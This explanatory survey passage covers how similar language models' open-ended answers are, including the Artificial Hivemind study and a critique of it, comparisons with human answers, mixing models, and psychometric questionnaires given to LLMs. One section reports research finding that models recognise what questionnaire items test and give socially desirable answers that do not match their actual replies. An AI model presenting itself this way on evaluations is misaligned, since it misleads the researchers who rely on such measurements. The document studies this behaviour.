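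The classes also depend heavily on wording and length. Liu put two answers in one class if they shared at least 40% of their pairs of adjacent characters. In a sample of 50 questions, Qwen3-14B's answers all fell into one class for 32% of questions when answers stopped at 40 tokens, but for only 8% at 200 tokens. On the full set of 790 questions, grouping answers by embeddings instead raised the single-class share from 40% to 79%.

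In another of Liu's measurements, though, DPO had a larger effect than SFT. The average entropy of the next token fell from 1.18 nats in the base model to 1.06 after SFT and 0.78 after DPO. An earlier paper, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, found that SFT and reward-based training affect the variety of next tokens and the variety of whole answers differently, so a training stage can have a much larger effect on one than on the other.

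Fortier and colleagues found that the answers were already very similar after SFT, with an average cosine similarity above 0.7 for most requests. DPO and RL raised it only modestly. They left the base models out of this comparison because the special prompts those models need would have distorted it. The narrowing therefore happened during SFT or earlier, but this comparison can't show which.

Researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the five topics they planned to test. The tuned model still had a favourite image for four of the topics (time, nostalgia, doubt and language), while its metaphors for hope were more varied. Since the fine-tuning data didn't cover these topics, the preferences probably came from the base model.

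The researchers then added a single metaphor per topic to the training data and trained again. When the added metaphor used the model's most common image for that topic, the image rose to between 48% and 92% of the metaphors, depending on the topic, but the sixth most common image reached only 1% to 12% when it was added instead. Adding an implausible image from food, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, and the model still compared time to a river.

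They conclude that SFT can amplify a preference but can't introduce one. Their follow-up contradicts the second part of that claim, because the model learned an implausible time metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times in the training data. Those copies made up less than 1% of the examples, and a commercial data set with millions of examples could easily repeat an idea more often. The experiments do show that SFT strengthens some images much more easily than others.

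Fortier and colleagues found that adding the assistant's friendly opening made metaphors more uniform in all three base models they tested. Qwen3 needed less prompting than the other two, and they suggest that its pretraining text may have contained more examples of instructions and answers. If some of those examples came from earlier chatbots, part of what looks like a base model's own preference could come from another model's post-training.

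Karouzos and colleagues base their case on a comparison of the Think and Instruct lines. Both lines used the same sequence of training methods, but Think lost nearly all of the variety it would lose during SFT, while Instruct still had much more variety when DPO began. They attribute this to Think having learned from only two models' answers. However, the data sets also differed in whether they contained written reasoning, and Instruct started from an already narrowed model. Either difference could have contributed. A cleaner test would start from the same base model, use the same prompts, and vary only how many models wrote the answers.

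The accounts from the base model and from the data could both be right. Fortier and colleagues mostly study which answer a model gives most often, while Karouzos and colleagues study how much its answers still vary. The base model could determine the most frequent answer, and the data could determine how consistently the assistant gives it. The One-Word Census is consistent with this, since its base models already ranked many common answers first and SFT made them give those answers more reliably.

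### How far apart models with the same base end up

All of these scores measure diversity within a single model, not the distance between assistants built on the same base model. Think and Instruct retain similar amounts of variety, but their answers could be nearly the same as each other's or quite different.

A researcher could measure this with the answers that such a study already collects. The separation between two models is the average distance between one answer from each, minus the average of their two within-model distances:

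separation = D₁₂ − (D₁ + D₂)/2

With cosine distance, the separation equals half the squared distance between the models' average embeddings, provided each embedding has length 1. Think's within-model distance is 0.12 and Instruct's is 0.11, for an average of 0.115. If both models gave the same distribution of answers, the average distance between an answer from Think and an answer from Instruct would also be 0.115, and the separation would be 0. If that distance were 0.20, the separation would be 0.20 − 0.115 = 0.085.

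The same calculation should include the base model. If both assistants are far from it but close to each other, post-training has moved them in the same direction. To compare independent training runs, Think and an RL-Zero model would be a more informative pair than Think and Instruct, because Instruct also went through Think's first round of SFT.

The existing evidence is indirect. Fortier and colleagues compared the favourite images of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, their own tuned version and Meta's assistant. The favourite sometimes differed between versions, which suggests that different post-training can bring out different preferences from the same base model. But the comparison covered only five metaphor topics, and the base model's favourites also changed with the examples in the prompt. When they replaced those examples with ones about nature, images such as mist, seed and fog became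 more common.

The two DeepSeek versions in the One-Word Census also share a base model, and one gave much more unusual answers than the other. However, their scores compare each version with the other models in the census, so they don't measure the distance between the two versions.

Differences between base models can also carry over to the assistants. With the assistant-style opening, the Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 base models all tended to compare doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Llama tended to compare time to a river, while OLMo and Qwen tended to compare it to a thief. To find out how much post-training adds to such differences, a study would need to apply the same set of post-training recipes to several base models.

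## Comparing models on open-ended requests

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) tested more than 70 language models, including some from rival companies, and reported that they give strikingly similar answers even to requests with many good answers. The study won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, according to the Allen School (2026), the University of Washington computer science school where Liwei Jiang is a doctoral student.

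In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed three of the study's main results. They concluded that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but they found more similarity than their stricter null model could explain.

### The Infinity-Chat experiment

Jiang and colleagues wanted to test requests that people really make, so they took 37,426 short English messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4o sorted the messages by whether they allowed several good answers, and the 26,070 that did became the Infinity-Chat data set. It includes "Name one meaning of life" and "Write a metaphor involving time", and 58% of the requests ask for creative writing.

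The main experiment used 100 of these requests. Three people judged each one, and at least two of the three considered it open-ended for 89 of the requests. The judges disagreed about how open the requests were. About 19% of their estimates put the number of reasonable answers below three, while 35% put it above twenty. Models' answers were only slightly less similar for requests that at least one judge thought had more than twenty reasonable answers (average cosine similarity 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the rest).

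Each model answered each request 50 times, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. For the 25 models in the main analysis, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of model-request combinations. Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p sampling, which drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. They report that 81% of pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.7, and 61% above 0.8, even with this method and a temperature of 2.

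The average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Qwen wrote identical mottos for a social media page, but this may only reflect shared training.

Rewording a request made little difference to how similar the answers were. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rephrase 30 of the requests four times each without changing their meaning, and 42 models answered all the versions. Answers to the same version had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for answers to different versions of the same request.

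The researchers also tested whether automatic raters recognise that different answers can be equally good. If a rater consistently prefers some of these answers to others, training can narrow the range of a model's answers. The researchers collected 31,250 human judgments, 25 for each item. The automatic scores correlated less with the average human rating on answers that people rated about equally than on the full set. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since correlations usually fall when the range of quality shrinks, so the result is only weak evidence that raters cause the similarity.

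### Two clusters or one river

The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues used principal component analysis to plot the 1,250 answers from 25 models along the two directions in which the answers varied most. They described the answers as forming "just two primary clusters", a large one that compares time to a river and a smaller one that compares it to a weaver.

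Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They added 11 topics, which they chose before collecting any data. They also obtained 43 models' original answers from Jiang and colleagues.

A two-dimensional plot can merge groups that are separate in the full embedding space. In the new data, two directions captured only 25% to 41% of the variance, depending on the topic and embedding model. Even the two-dimensional plot showed about six groups for the topic of time. Schaeffer and colleagues applied three clustering methods to the full embeddings of the original answers and found 4, 5 and at least 42 clusters.

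This wide range is a reason not to treat each cluster of embeddings as one idea. To count the ideas directly, the researchers had Claude Fable 5 read each answer and record what the answer compared time to.

| Comparison | Original answers (43 models) | New answers (15 models) |
|---|---|---|
| River | 90.2% | 80.5% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| Weaver or weaving | 3.3% | 13.6% |

The shares can add up to more than 100% because some answers offer several metaphors. In the new data, 132 of the 750 answers did this, mostly from five of the models. Since nine in ten of the original answers used a river, many of the 42 clusters were probably different wordings of the same comparison.

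Both groups therefore agree that one idea dominates. After the correction, the answers look more concentrated than two clusters of similar size would. Schaeffer and colleagues think the distinction still matters for finding a remedy. Many other ideas already appear occasionally, so a new prompt might make them more common. If models could produce only two ideas, new prompts would do little to increase variety.

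Of the twelve topics, time had the highest average similarity between responses from the same model, so the river metaphor's share shouldn't be taken as typical of metaphors in general.

### A stricter null model

The original study compared its scores with the similarity of answers to different requests, such as an introduction to an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. The median similarity of such pairs is only about 0.11, and about 0.05% of them exceeded 0.8, so a score above 0.8 looked remarkable.

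But almost any two sensible answers to the same request would beat this null, whether people or models wrote them. The stricter null therefore uses answers to the same request that express different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues built this null in two ways from the original models' answers. For 50 requests, they grouped the answers by embedding and compared answers from different groups. For each of 15 requests, Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers and sorted them by main idea, without seeing the embeddings. The table compares the results with the figures Jiang and colleagues reported for min-p sampling.

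| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same request, different embedding groups | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, different ideas according to Claude | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request and model, any ideas (min-p) | not reported | 81% | 61% |

A similarity above 0.7 is thus normal for answers with different ideas, and one above 0.8 isn't unusual. The stricter null explains much of the similarity but not all of it, because the original pairs still exceeded 0.8 about twice as often as pairs from different embedding groups and three times as often as pairs that Claude judged to have different ideas.

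A simple calculation shows how large the remaining effect could be. Suppose 20% of pairs with different ideas exceed 0.8, and every pair with the same idea does. Then about 52% of all pairs must share an idea for 61% to exceed 0.8. If 32% of pairs with different ideas exceed 0.8, the required share falls to about 43%. Both figures are minimums, because some pairs with the same idea will score below 0.8. If the two sets of pairs are otherwise comparable, two answers from the same model would share an idea roughly half the time or more.

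The two sets of pairs may not be fully comparable. Both answers in each original pair came from the same model, while the pairs with different ideas came from the pooled answers of 43 models, so a model's own phrasing could raise the similarity of the original pairs. The ratios of two and three are also only approximate, because the 61% comes from a chart that seems to show the average similarity for each request instead of the similarity of single pairs.

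The remaining effect is mainly repetition within a model. The evidence for similarity between models is weaker on this scale, because the lowest of their averages, which range from 0.71 to 0.82, is almost the same as the score for pairs with different ideas. The least similar models could be giving different ideas most of the time, but the most similar probably share ideas more often. The comparison is also rough, because it sets averages over 100 requests against medians from smaller sets.

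The stricter null comes from language models' answers, so a writing style shared by the models would raise it and hide part of the convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues checked for this by comparing answers to different requests. Two answers from the same model had a similarity of 0.111, and two from different models had 0.109, so a model's own style adds almost nothing to similarity when the topics differ. It could still matter when the topic is the same, and this test can't detect a style that all models share.

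Even with one embedding model, the similarity threshold needs calibrating separately for each request. The median similarity between different ideas was above 0.7 for 30 of the 50 requests and below it for the rest. Reading the ideas directly is better still, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that cosine similarity only modestly predicts whether two answers share an idea.

The same problem affects requests that contain much of the answer. *Same Lesson, Different Story* (Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues, 2026) reports strong convergence between four models that wrote stories from proverbs in 15 languages. Two stories based on the same proverb should have similar morals whoever writes them. To show that the models converge beyond this, a researcher would need to compare their stories with ones people wrote from the same proverbs.

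### How many models are among the closest answers

Jiang and colleagues also measured similarity between models without a threshold. For each request, they pooled the 1,250 answers from 25 models, found the 50 most similar answers and counted how many models had written them. The average was about 8 models. They took this as a sign of convergence because the count would be 1 if each model's answers formed a separate group.

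They didn't say what the count would be if the models were indistinguishable. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated it by imagining 50 answers drawn at random. Such a draw would miss any given model about 12% of the time, so it would include about 22 of the 25 models on average (25 × 0.88). The observed count of 8 is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing.

The count is hard to interpret without knowing what 25 truly different writers would produce on the same request. It can also miss agreement between models. If one model repeats a sentence word for word 50 times, its answers fill all 50 places and the count is 1, even if every other model expresses the same idea in its own words.

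### Asking for less obvious answers

Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to change how they train models, because min-p sampling had not removed the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method doesn't rule out other remedies, and that the study tested no changes to training. They also doubt that min-p was a good test. An earlier reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's developers found no gain in diversity or quality over ordinary sampling.

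Changing the prompt is a simpler remedy, because a company can add instructions to its product without retraining the model or involving the user. Schaeffer and colleagues chose five new wordings in advance and tested them on the twelve metaphor topics. One asked for a metaphor from an unexpected field. Another told the model to think of what most language models would write and do something else. The most effective wording told the model it was a poet known for startling images.

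All five wordings increased variety on most of the embedding measures. With the poet prompt, the effective rank of one model's answers rose from 17.4 to 28.9 on average, and that of the pooled answers rose from 43.7 to 120.2. Longer answers can't explain this, because the most effective wording produced the shortest answers.

It is less clear whether the models had more ideas. In a separate test, a language model sorted the answers by their main idea. With the strongest wordings, the most common idea's share of the classified answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. With those wordings, the sorting model also failed to classify 39% to 45% of the answers, up from 20%, so the count may have missed some new ideas.

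The new wordings had less effect on how much the models differed from one another. With the poet prompt, the effective rank of the models' average answers rose by 26%, but the average distance between those answers didn't increase reliably. The researchers also didn't test whether the new metaphors were any good, and a prompt that produces stranger metaphors may not help a reader who wants a clear one.

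The result doesn't contradict Jiang and colleagues' test of rephrased requests, since those versions kept the original meaning and didn't ask for originality.

Jiang and colleagues don't appear to have replied to the critique directly. They revised their paper on 6 October 2026 and softened some of the disputed wording, but the new version doesn't cite the critique.

### Comparing models with people

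Whether models are too similar depends partly on how similar people's answers would be. The comparison of time to a river is ancient, and people asked for a metaphor for time might also choose it often. Many people would complete "as busy as a" with the same word, so even identical answers don't prove there is a hivemind. Neither *Artificial Hivemind* nor the critique includes people's answers to the same requests.

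Rating answers one at a time can't show how much models differ. Jiang and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett's *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) for the finding that models' creative answers tend to be alike even when each one gets a high creativity score.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* does include human answers. It uses 390 requests in 13 languages from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers around the world. Most requests had at least three human answers, and each of the 23 models answered every request 50 times. The average similarities were as follows.

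| Two answers from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

The like-for-like comparison, between different models and different people, gives a difference of 0.093. The researchers also compare one model with different people, because someone who used to hear from many people may now consult a single assistant. That difference is 0.200.

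The table has no row for the same person answering twice, because people, unlike models, remember their earlier answers. A person who has just compared time to a river may repeat the idea to be consistent or avoid it to be original. Waiting a year would weaken the memory, but the person might have changed by then. Researchers could ask a person for several different answers in one sitting, but they would then have to give models the same instruction and show each model its earlier answers.

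The models wrote about four times as much as the people, averaging 2,337 characters compared with 585. The researchers therefore cut all answers to 500 characters and compared them by their shared four-character sequences, a measure that uses no embeddings. The difference between one model and several people fell only from 0.141 to 0.138. It also remained in two other embedding spaces, though it shrank from 0.200 to 0.143 in one of them.

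The researchers made these checks only for repeated answers from one model. The 0.093 difference between models and people comes from a fairer comparison, but they measured it in just one embedding space and with full-length answers.

The difference also varies by language. In Basque, two people's answers were more alike than two models' answers, while the reverse was true in the other twelve languages. Even in Basque, answers from the same model were on average more alike than answers from different people. Across languages, models that were better at translating into a language tended to show a larger difference from people when writing in it. A low similarity score can therefore reflect poor command of a language.

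Collecting new human answers has become difficult because participants may use a chatbot. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three requests and suspected that most of the submissions were machine-written, so they didn't use the results. If some supposedly human answers come from chatbots, people will probably look more like models than they are, which could hide a real difference between them.

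Researchers disagree about how common AI-written responses are. Westwood (2025) argued that they are a grave threat to online surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, question the evidence that the contamination is real and substantial. One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it. They published their reply themselves after the journal *PNAS* rejected it. Even if contamination is rare in surveys with short answers, it could be more common when people are paid to write stories or essays, because a chatbot saves them more time.

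To check that people aren't using chatbots to write their answers, a researcher can supervise them or ask them to document how they wrote. Text from before chatbots became common avoids the problem, but it rarely answers the exact requests a study tests.

### Mixing several models

If one model varies too little, it might help to take each answer from a different model. The figures from *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* allow a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose a program picks one of K models at random for each answer. Two answers then come from the same model with probability 1/K, so their average distance is

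D = W/K + B × (1 − 1/K)

The average distance within one model is W = 1 − 0.857 = 0.143, and the average distance between two models is B = 1 − 0.750 = 0.250.

| Models in the mix | Average distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 0.197 |
| 5 | 0.229 |
| 23 | 0.245 |
| Different people | 0.343 |

Adding a second model provides half of the maximum gain from mixing models, and each further model adds less. With any number of similar models, the average distance can't exceed 0.250, which is 73% of the distance between people. Average distance doesn't measure the number of ideas, because rare ideas change it only slightly.

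A mix can also be less varied than its most varied member. Suppose one model has an average distance of 0.24 within its own answers, another has 0.10, and the average distance between the two models' answers is 0.25. An equal mix has an average distance of ¼ × 0.24 + ¼ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.25, or 0.21. That is more than the two models' average of 0.17 but less than the first model's 0.24, so someone who uses the first model would lose variety by switching to the mix.

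In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested mixing on YouTube comments. They collected more than a million human comments on about 7,500 videos about news, pop culture and technology. These comments date from mid-2018 to mid-2019, before chatbots could have written many of them. The researchers also used 35 models from nine providers, and up to about 15 of these models wrote comments on each video. The models received a text description of the video, and the researchers matched the lengths of the models' comments to those of the human comments.

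They compared four ways of producing comments:

- one model with no further guidance;
- one model that receives different aspects to write about, such as a technical comparison or a joke;
- several models with no further guidance;
- several models, each with its own aspect.

A set of comments can be varied without resembling what people write, for example if the comments are about unrelated subjects, so the researchers measured three properties. Dispersion is how much the comments in a set differ from one another. Coverage is the share of themes in the human comments that also appear in the generated set, with common themes counting more. Alignment is how closely the distribution of generated comments matches the human one.

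Combining several models with different aspects brought the comments closer to the human ones, but Tripto and colleagues conclude that human diversity "remains unmatched". In one example, single models' comments on a trailer for the game PUBG covered common subjects such as its quality. The combined method also produced a niche reference to the game's phrase "winner winner chicken dinner".

The combined method benefited somewhat from the human comments, because the researchers found the aspects by clustering the real comments on each video. A company generating comments for a new video would not have these aspects, so the researchers also tested newer videos with aspects proposed by a language model. The human reference is probably also too narrow, since it includes at most the 400 top-ranked comments per video and leaves out replies.

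## Using values and personality questionnaires

Psychologists often measure personality and values by asking people how well short statements describe them. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models. The answers are numbers on a fixed scale, so researchers can compare models with each other and with large samples of people without using embeddings.

Two kinds of questionnaire are common. Big Five questionnaires score openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. Questionnaires based on Shalom Schwartz's theory score ten basic values, such as power, tradition, benevolence (care for people close to you) and universalism (care for all people and for nature).

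### From answers to a profile

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires with 157 statements in all. The statements covered the Big Five, moral views, thinking style, and attitudes to dominance and cruelty. They sent each statement in a separate request, so the model couldn't see its earlier answers. They instructed the model to answer as an AI, not to play a human, and to give only a number, or "N/A" if the statement had no stable equivalent for an AI. Each model completed the set five times in English and five times in Chinese.

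Agreement with some statements lowers the score, so researchers reverse those answers before averaging. On a scale from 1 to 5, they subtract the answer from 6. Suppose a model answers 4 to "I am talkative" and 2 to "I am quiet". The second answer becomes 4, and the extraversion score is the average, 4. The model's profile is its set of scores for all the traits. Because questionnaires use different scales, Shao and colleagues convert every score to a range from 0 to 1, so a 4 on a five-point scale becomes 0.75.

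Models don't always give valid answers. Shao and colleagues allowed up to five attempts per statement, but 13.3% of statements still had no valid answer. The figure was 1.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Missing answers were common for extraversion and emotional stability but rare for dominance and cruelty. Each trait score is calculated from the valid answers only, so two models' extraversion scores may be based on different statements.

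### Ways to compare profiles

The correlation between two profiles shows whether the models have their high and low scores on the same traits. It ignores the overall level. If one model scores half a point higher than another on all five traits, their correlation is 1. Euclidean distance does register the level:

distance = √[Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the two models' scores on trait i, and the distance in the example is √(5 × 0.25), or 1.12.

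To test whether models differ, researchers take one trait at a time and compare the variation between models with the variation between repeated runs of the same model. If the models were identical, testing 20 traits at the usual 5% threshold would produce one false positive on average, so researchers lower the threshold as the number of tests grows.

Researchers can place a model within the human population by subtracting the average human score from the model's score and dividing by the standard deviation among people. Shao and colleagues did this for the Big Five traits, using answers from 603,322 people. The models resembled people most on extraversion. They generally scored higher and varied less than people on the other four traits.

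### Two studies from September 2026

The results of two studies from the same month seem to conflict on how much models differ. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that models "group tightly together" at the edge of human value space. Shao and colleagues found differences between the nine models they studied on 19 of 20 traits.

Zhang and colleagues tested 106 models with 242 questions from the World Values Survey, whose latest wave covers about 95,000 people. They put each question to each model in 625 invented situations, or about 150,000 queries per model. They converted people's and models' answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. The survey wasn't designed for this, so five language models decided by majority vote which values each question reflects. All five linked the question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, although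 benevolence seems at least as good a match, so the names of the values in the results should be read with some caution.

In Zhang and colleagues' main table, the mean distance from the average person was 0.98 for closed models and 0.75 for open models. The mean distance between two people was 0.53. This comparison understates how unusual the models are, because two random people are typically about 1.4 times as far from each other as each is from the average person.

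Models can differ reliably and still be close together by human standards. Suppose people average 0 on some trait, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Two models score 1.8 and 2.1, and repeated runs of either model have a standard deviation of 0.1. The gap of 0.3 between the models is three times the standard deviation across runs but less than a third of the standard deviation across people.

With five runs per model, the gap is 4.7 times its standard error, so a test would easily detect it. The two models are at about the 96th and 98th percentiles of human scores. But if human scores follow a bell curve, 83% of pairs of people differ by more than these two models do.

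The test result doesn't measure the size of a difference, because more runs make smaller gaps detectable. With 500 runs per model, a gap of 0.03 would be as many standard errors wide as a larger gap with fewer runs. A difference on 19 traits also doesn't mean that every pair of models differs on all 19, because the test shows only that the models are not all the same on each trait. In Shao and colleagues' data, many of the largest differences involved Kimi-K2, while the two Claude models had few large differences between them.

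So the two findings are compatible in principle, but the claim of a tight group is too strong for the figures that Zhang and colleagues report. It relies partly on a two-dimensional map made with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbours together but can distort larger distances. In the original ten dimensions, Doubao 1.5 was 0.54 from the average person and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.51 away, so the two models must be at least 0.97 apart, nearly twice the average distance between two people. The six GPT models in the table were all between 0.95 and 1.14 from the average person. These distances are consistent with a tight group but don't prove one, because the models could lie in different directions from the average person.

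Zhang and colleagues also report that, for 11 of 21 representative models, variance within the model was lower than variance within the least varied national population.

### Why raw correlations run high

Fu and Shi (2025), in *You Are Rejected!*, gave 12 models a hiring test for software engineers, in which the models rated 216 statements from 1 to 9. The correlation was above 0.7 for 48 of the 66 pairs of models, including all 45 pairs without Qwen3-32B or DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-32B was the outlier, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.60, and DeepSeek-R1 was also less similar to the rest. Fu and Shi concluded that the models have almost the same personality.

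However, every model received the same advice on how to answer. The prompt told the models to maximise their chance of passing, listed the traits recruiters want and suggested scores, such as 8 or 9 for enjoying complex problems. People who followed this advice would probably answer similarly too. Each model also took the test only once, so it's unclear whether Qwen3-32B would be an outlier again.

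Raw correlations can be high even without such advice. If nearly all models rate themselves as kind and fair and reject dominance and cruelty, this shared pattern largely determines the correlations. In the following example, two models differ from the average model in exactly opposite ways.

| Trait | Average of many models | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
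| Fairness | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Dominance | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Cruelty | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The raw correlation between A and B is 0.97, because both have two high scores and two low ones. Centring subtracts the average model's score on each trait. This leaves +0.05, −0.05, +0.05 and −0.05 for A, and the same values with opposite signs for B, so the correlation becomes −1. Both results are correct. The raw correlation shows that the models share a broad pattern, and the centred one shows how their differences from the average model are related.

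The same reasoning gives a rough way to interpret a raw correlation. If the shared pattern has variance S across traits and each model's independent departures from it have variance D, the expected correlation is about S/(S + D). At a correlation of 0.8, the shared pattern has four times the variance of the departures, which also include random noise.

Researchers also use "centring" to mean subtracting the midpoint of the scale, which is 0.5 here. Every trait score falls by the same amount, so the correlation stays at 0.97. Neither kind of centring changes the Euclidean distance, because each subtracts the same number from both models' scores on any given trait.

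Shao and colleagues used both kinds. The average model scored high relative to the midpoint on openness, emotional stability, conscientiousness and fairness, and low on cruelty and dominance. After they subtracted this average profile, systematic differences between models remained. Kimi-K2, for instance, had the most pronounced scores for dominance and opposition to equality. The two Gemini models differed clearly from each other, although they come from the same company.

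Centred correlations need their own null baseline, because subtracting the group's average makes the models' departures from it sum to zero. If one model is above average, others must be below it. When nine models have equally large departures, the average correlation between pairs is −1/8, or about −0.13, regardless of how the models answer. A correlation of 0 between two of them is therefore slightly above average.

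Centring also magnifies noise, because it may leave only small differences. Repeated runs can show whether those differences are stable. Shao and colleagues found that profiles from the same model were much closer together than profiles from different models. A classifier identified the model from its numerical answers with 81% to 83% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Accuracy was 67% to 78% using only the pattern of missing answers.

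### Wording, scale direction and agreement

A profile can change with details of the questionnaire unrelated to personality. Shao and colleagues repeated their study with slightly reworded instructions. The scores of the two GPT-5.4 models changed less than those of other models. Scores on the moral questionnaire changed the most. The second round took place about two months after the first, so updates to the models might explain some of the change.

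Run-to-run noise also adds to the measured sensitivity, because Shao and colleagues averaged the size of the changes and ignored their direction. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, two runs differ by about 0.11 on average even when the wording has no effect. Researchers should subtract this amount, or compare averages over several runs, before attributing a change to the wording.

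The direction of the scale can matter too. Fu and Shi reversed it for two DeepSeek models, so that 1 meant the strongest agreement and 9 the strongest disagreement. DeepSeek 3.1's average for desirable statements went from 8.3 to 2.5, which corresponds to 7.5 on the original scale. The model still agreed, but 0.8 points less strongly. Presenting the scale in both directions and averaging the results reduces this problem.

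Models may also tend to agree with any statement, whatever its content. On the original scale, DeepSeek 3.1 gave an average of 6.8 to statements that the company wanted applicants to reject. On the reversed scale, its average was equivalent to 6.1, which still indicates agreement. Fu and Shi conclude that the models have no systematic preference for positive scores. Reversing the scale rules out a simple preference for high numbers, but a model that agrees with everything would still pass this test.

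Reverse-scored statements can cancel this bias. Suppose a model's true level of extraversion is 3 on a five-point scale, but it adds a point of agreement to every answer. It gives 4 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". After reversal, the second answer becomes 2, and the average is 3, which matches the true level. This works only if the questionnaire has as many reversed statements as ordinary ones and the bias affects both equally.

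In a forced-choice questionnaire, the model has to pick which statement describes it better, such as "I am organised" or "I am kind", instead of rating each one separately. This prevents it from agreeing with everything. The statements should be equally desirable, because otherwise the model can still pick the more flattering one.

However, simple forced-choice scores are relative. If a model chooses once between every pair of the Big Five traits, and each choice gives one trait a point, its scores always add up to ten. A model high on all five traits could therefore get the same scores as a model low on all five. Ratings are better for comparing models' overall levels, and forced choice is better for finding each model's priorities. None of these studies gave the same models both formats, so they can't show how much the format changes the measured differences between models.

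### Do the profiles match what models write for users?

Stable answers to a questionnaire are useful evidence about behaviour only if they predict something besides other questionnaire answers. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eight open models. Each model answered a long and a short questionnaire for Schwartz's values and for the Big Five.

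For comparison, Song and colleagues used 104 real requests, including personal dilemmas, with five prepared replies to each. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how close the replies were to their own thinking. A reply counted as expressing benevolence, for example, if these ratings had a correlation of at least 0.30 with people's benevolence scores. Song and colleagues then calculated the probability each model gave to the replies that expressed each value or trait. This produced a second profile, based on what the model was likely to write.

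They ranked the values and traits within each profile and correlated the rankings. The table shows the averages over the eight models.

| Profiles compared | Schwartz values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaires | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Replies and long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Replies and short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The questionnaires correlated much more strongly with each other than with the models' replies, partly because the short questionnaires are abridged versions of the long ones. But the correlations with the replies were low regardless of this overlap, and for some models they were negative.

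The questionnaire answers also looked more coherent than the replies. The value that a statement was meant to measure explained 53% of the variance in answers to the long values questionnaire, compared with 23% expected by chance. For the long Big Five questionnaire, the intended trait explained 49%, compared with 9% expected by chance. The intended value or trait explained no more of the variance in the reply probabilities than expected by chance.

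Song and colleagues suspected that models recognise what a statement is testing. They asked the models which value or trait each item measured. The average F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.69 and 0.83 for questionnaire statements but 0.09 for the replies. They then rewrote 84 statements to make the purpose less obvious. "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The variance explained fell from 49% to 24% for the Big Five and from 53% to 43% for values, though the drop for values could be due to chance.

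Post-training seems to strengthen this effect. In four pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training raised the variance explained on the original values questionnaire from 42% to 61%, but made no difference on the disguised version. Questionnaire profiles may therefore share a pattern of kindness and fairness partly because models recognise the test and give the socially desirable answer.

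Song and colleagues also told models to answer as, for example, an older or a left-wing person. The resulting changes in questionnaire scores resembled real differences between groups of people (average cosine similarities of 0.60 and 0.47 for the two values questionnaires), but the changes in reply probabilities did not (−0.03).

### The case for questionnaires

The reply measure has weaknesses too, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the questionnaire is wrong. The probability of a reply depends on its length and how unusual its wording is, as well as the values it expresses. The result held when Song and colleagues adjusted for length, but replies that express power and replies that express benevolence mostly answer different requests in different words, so a value could rank low because its replies use wording that models rarely produce. The models also scored fixed replies instead of writing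 freely, although the fixed replies were not implausible. When the researchers mixed the five prepared replies with ten that the model had written, the most probable prepared reply typically ranked fourth of the 15.

People's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with, even among participants whose data the researchers had not used to link replies to values. So the questions are relevant to everyday replies, but a model's answers to them may not be. The disguised statements may help, because they brought questionnaire profiles closer to the reply profiles for both values and personality.

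Questionnaires also help tell models apart, whether or not they predict other behaviour. Shao and colleagues' classifier still identified up to 78% of profiles when they trained it on English answers and tested it on Chinese ones, and up to 73% when they did the reverse. This is good evidence that models differ consistently in how they describe themselves, but not that a model with a higher agreeableness score will treat users more kindly.

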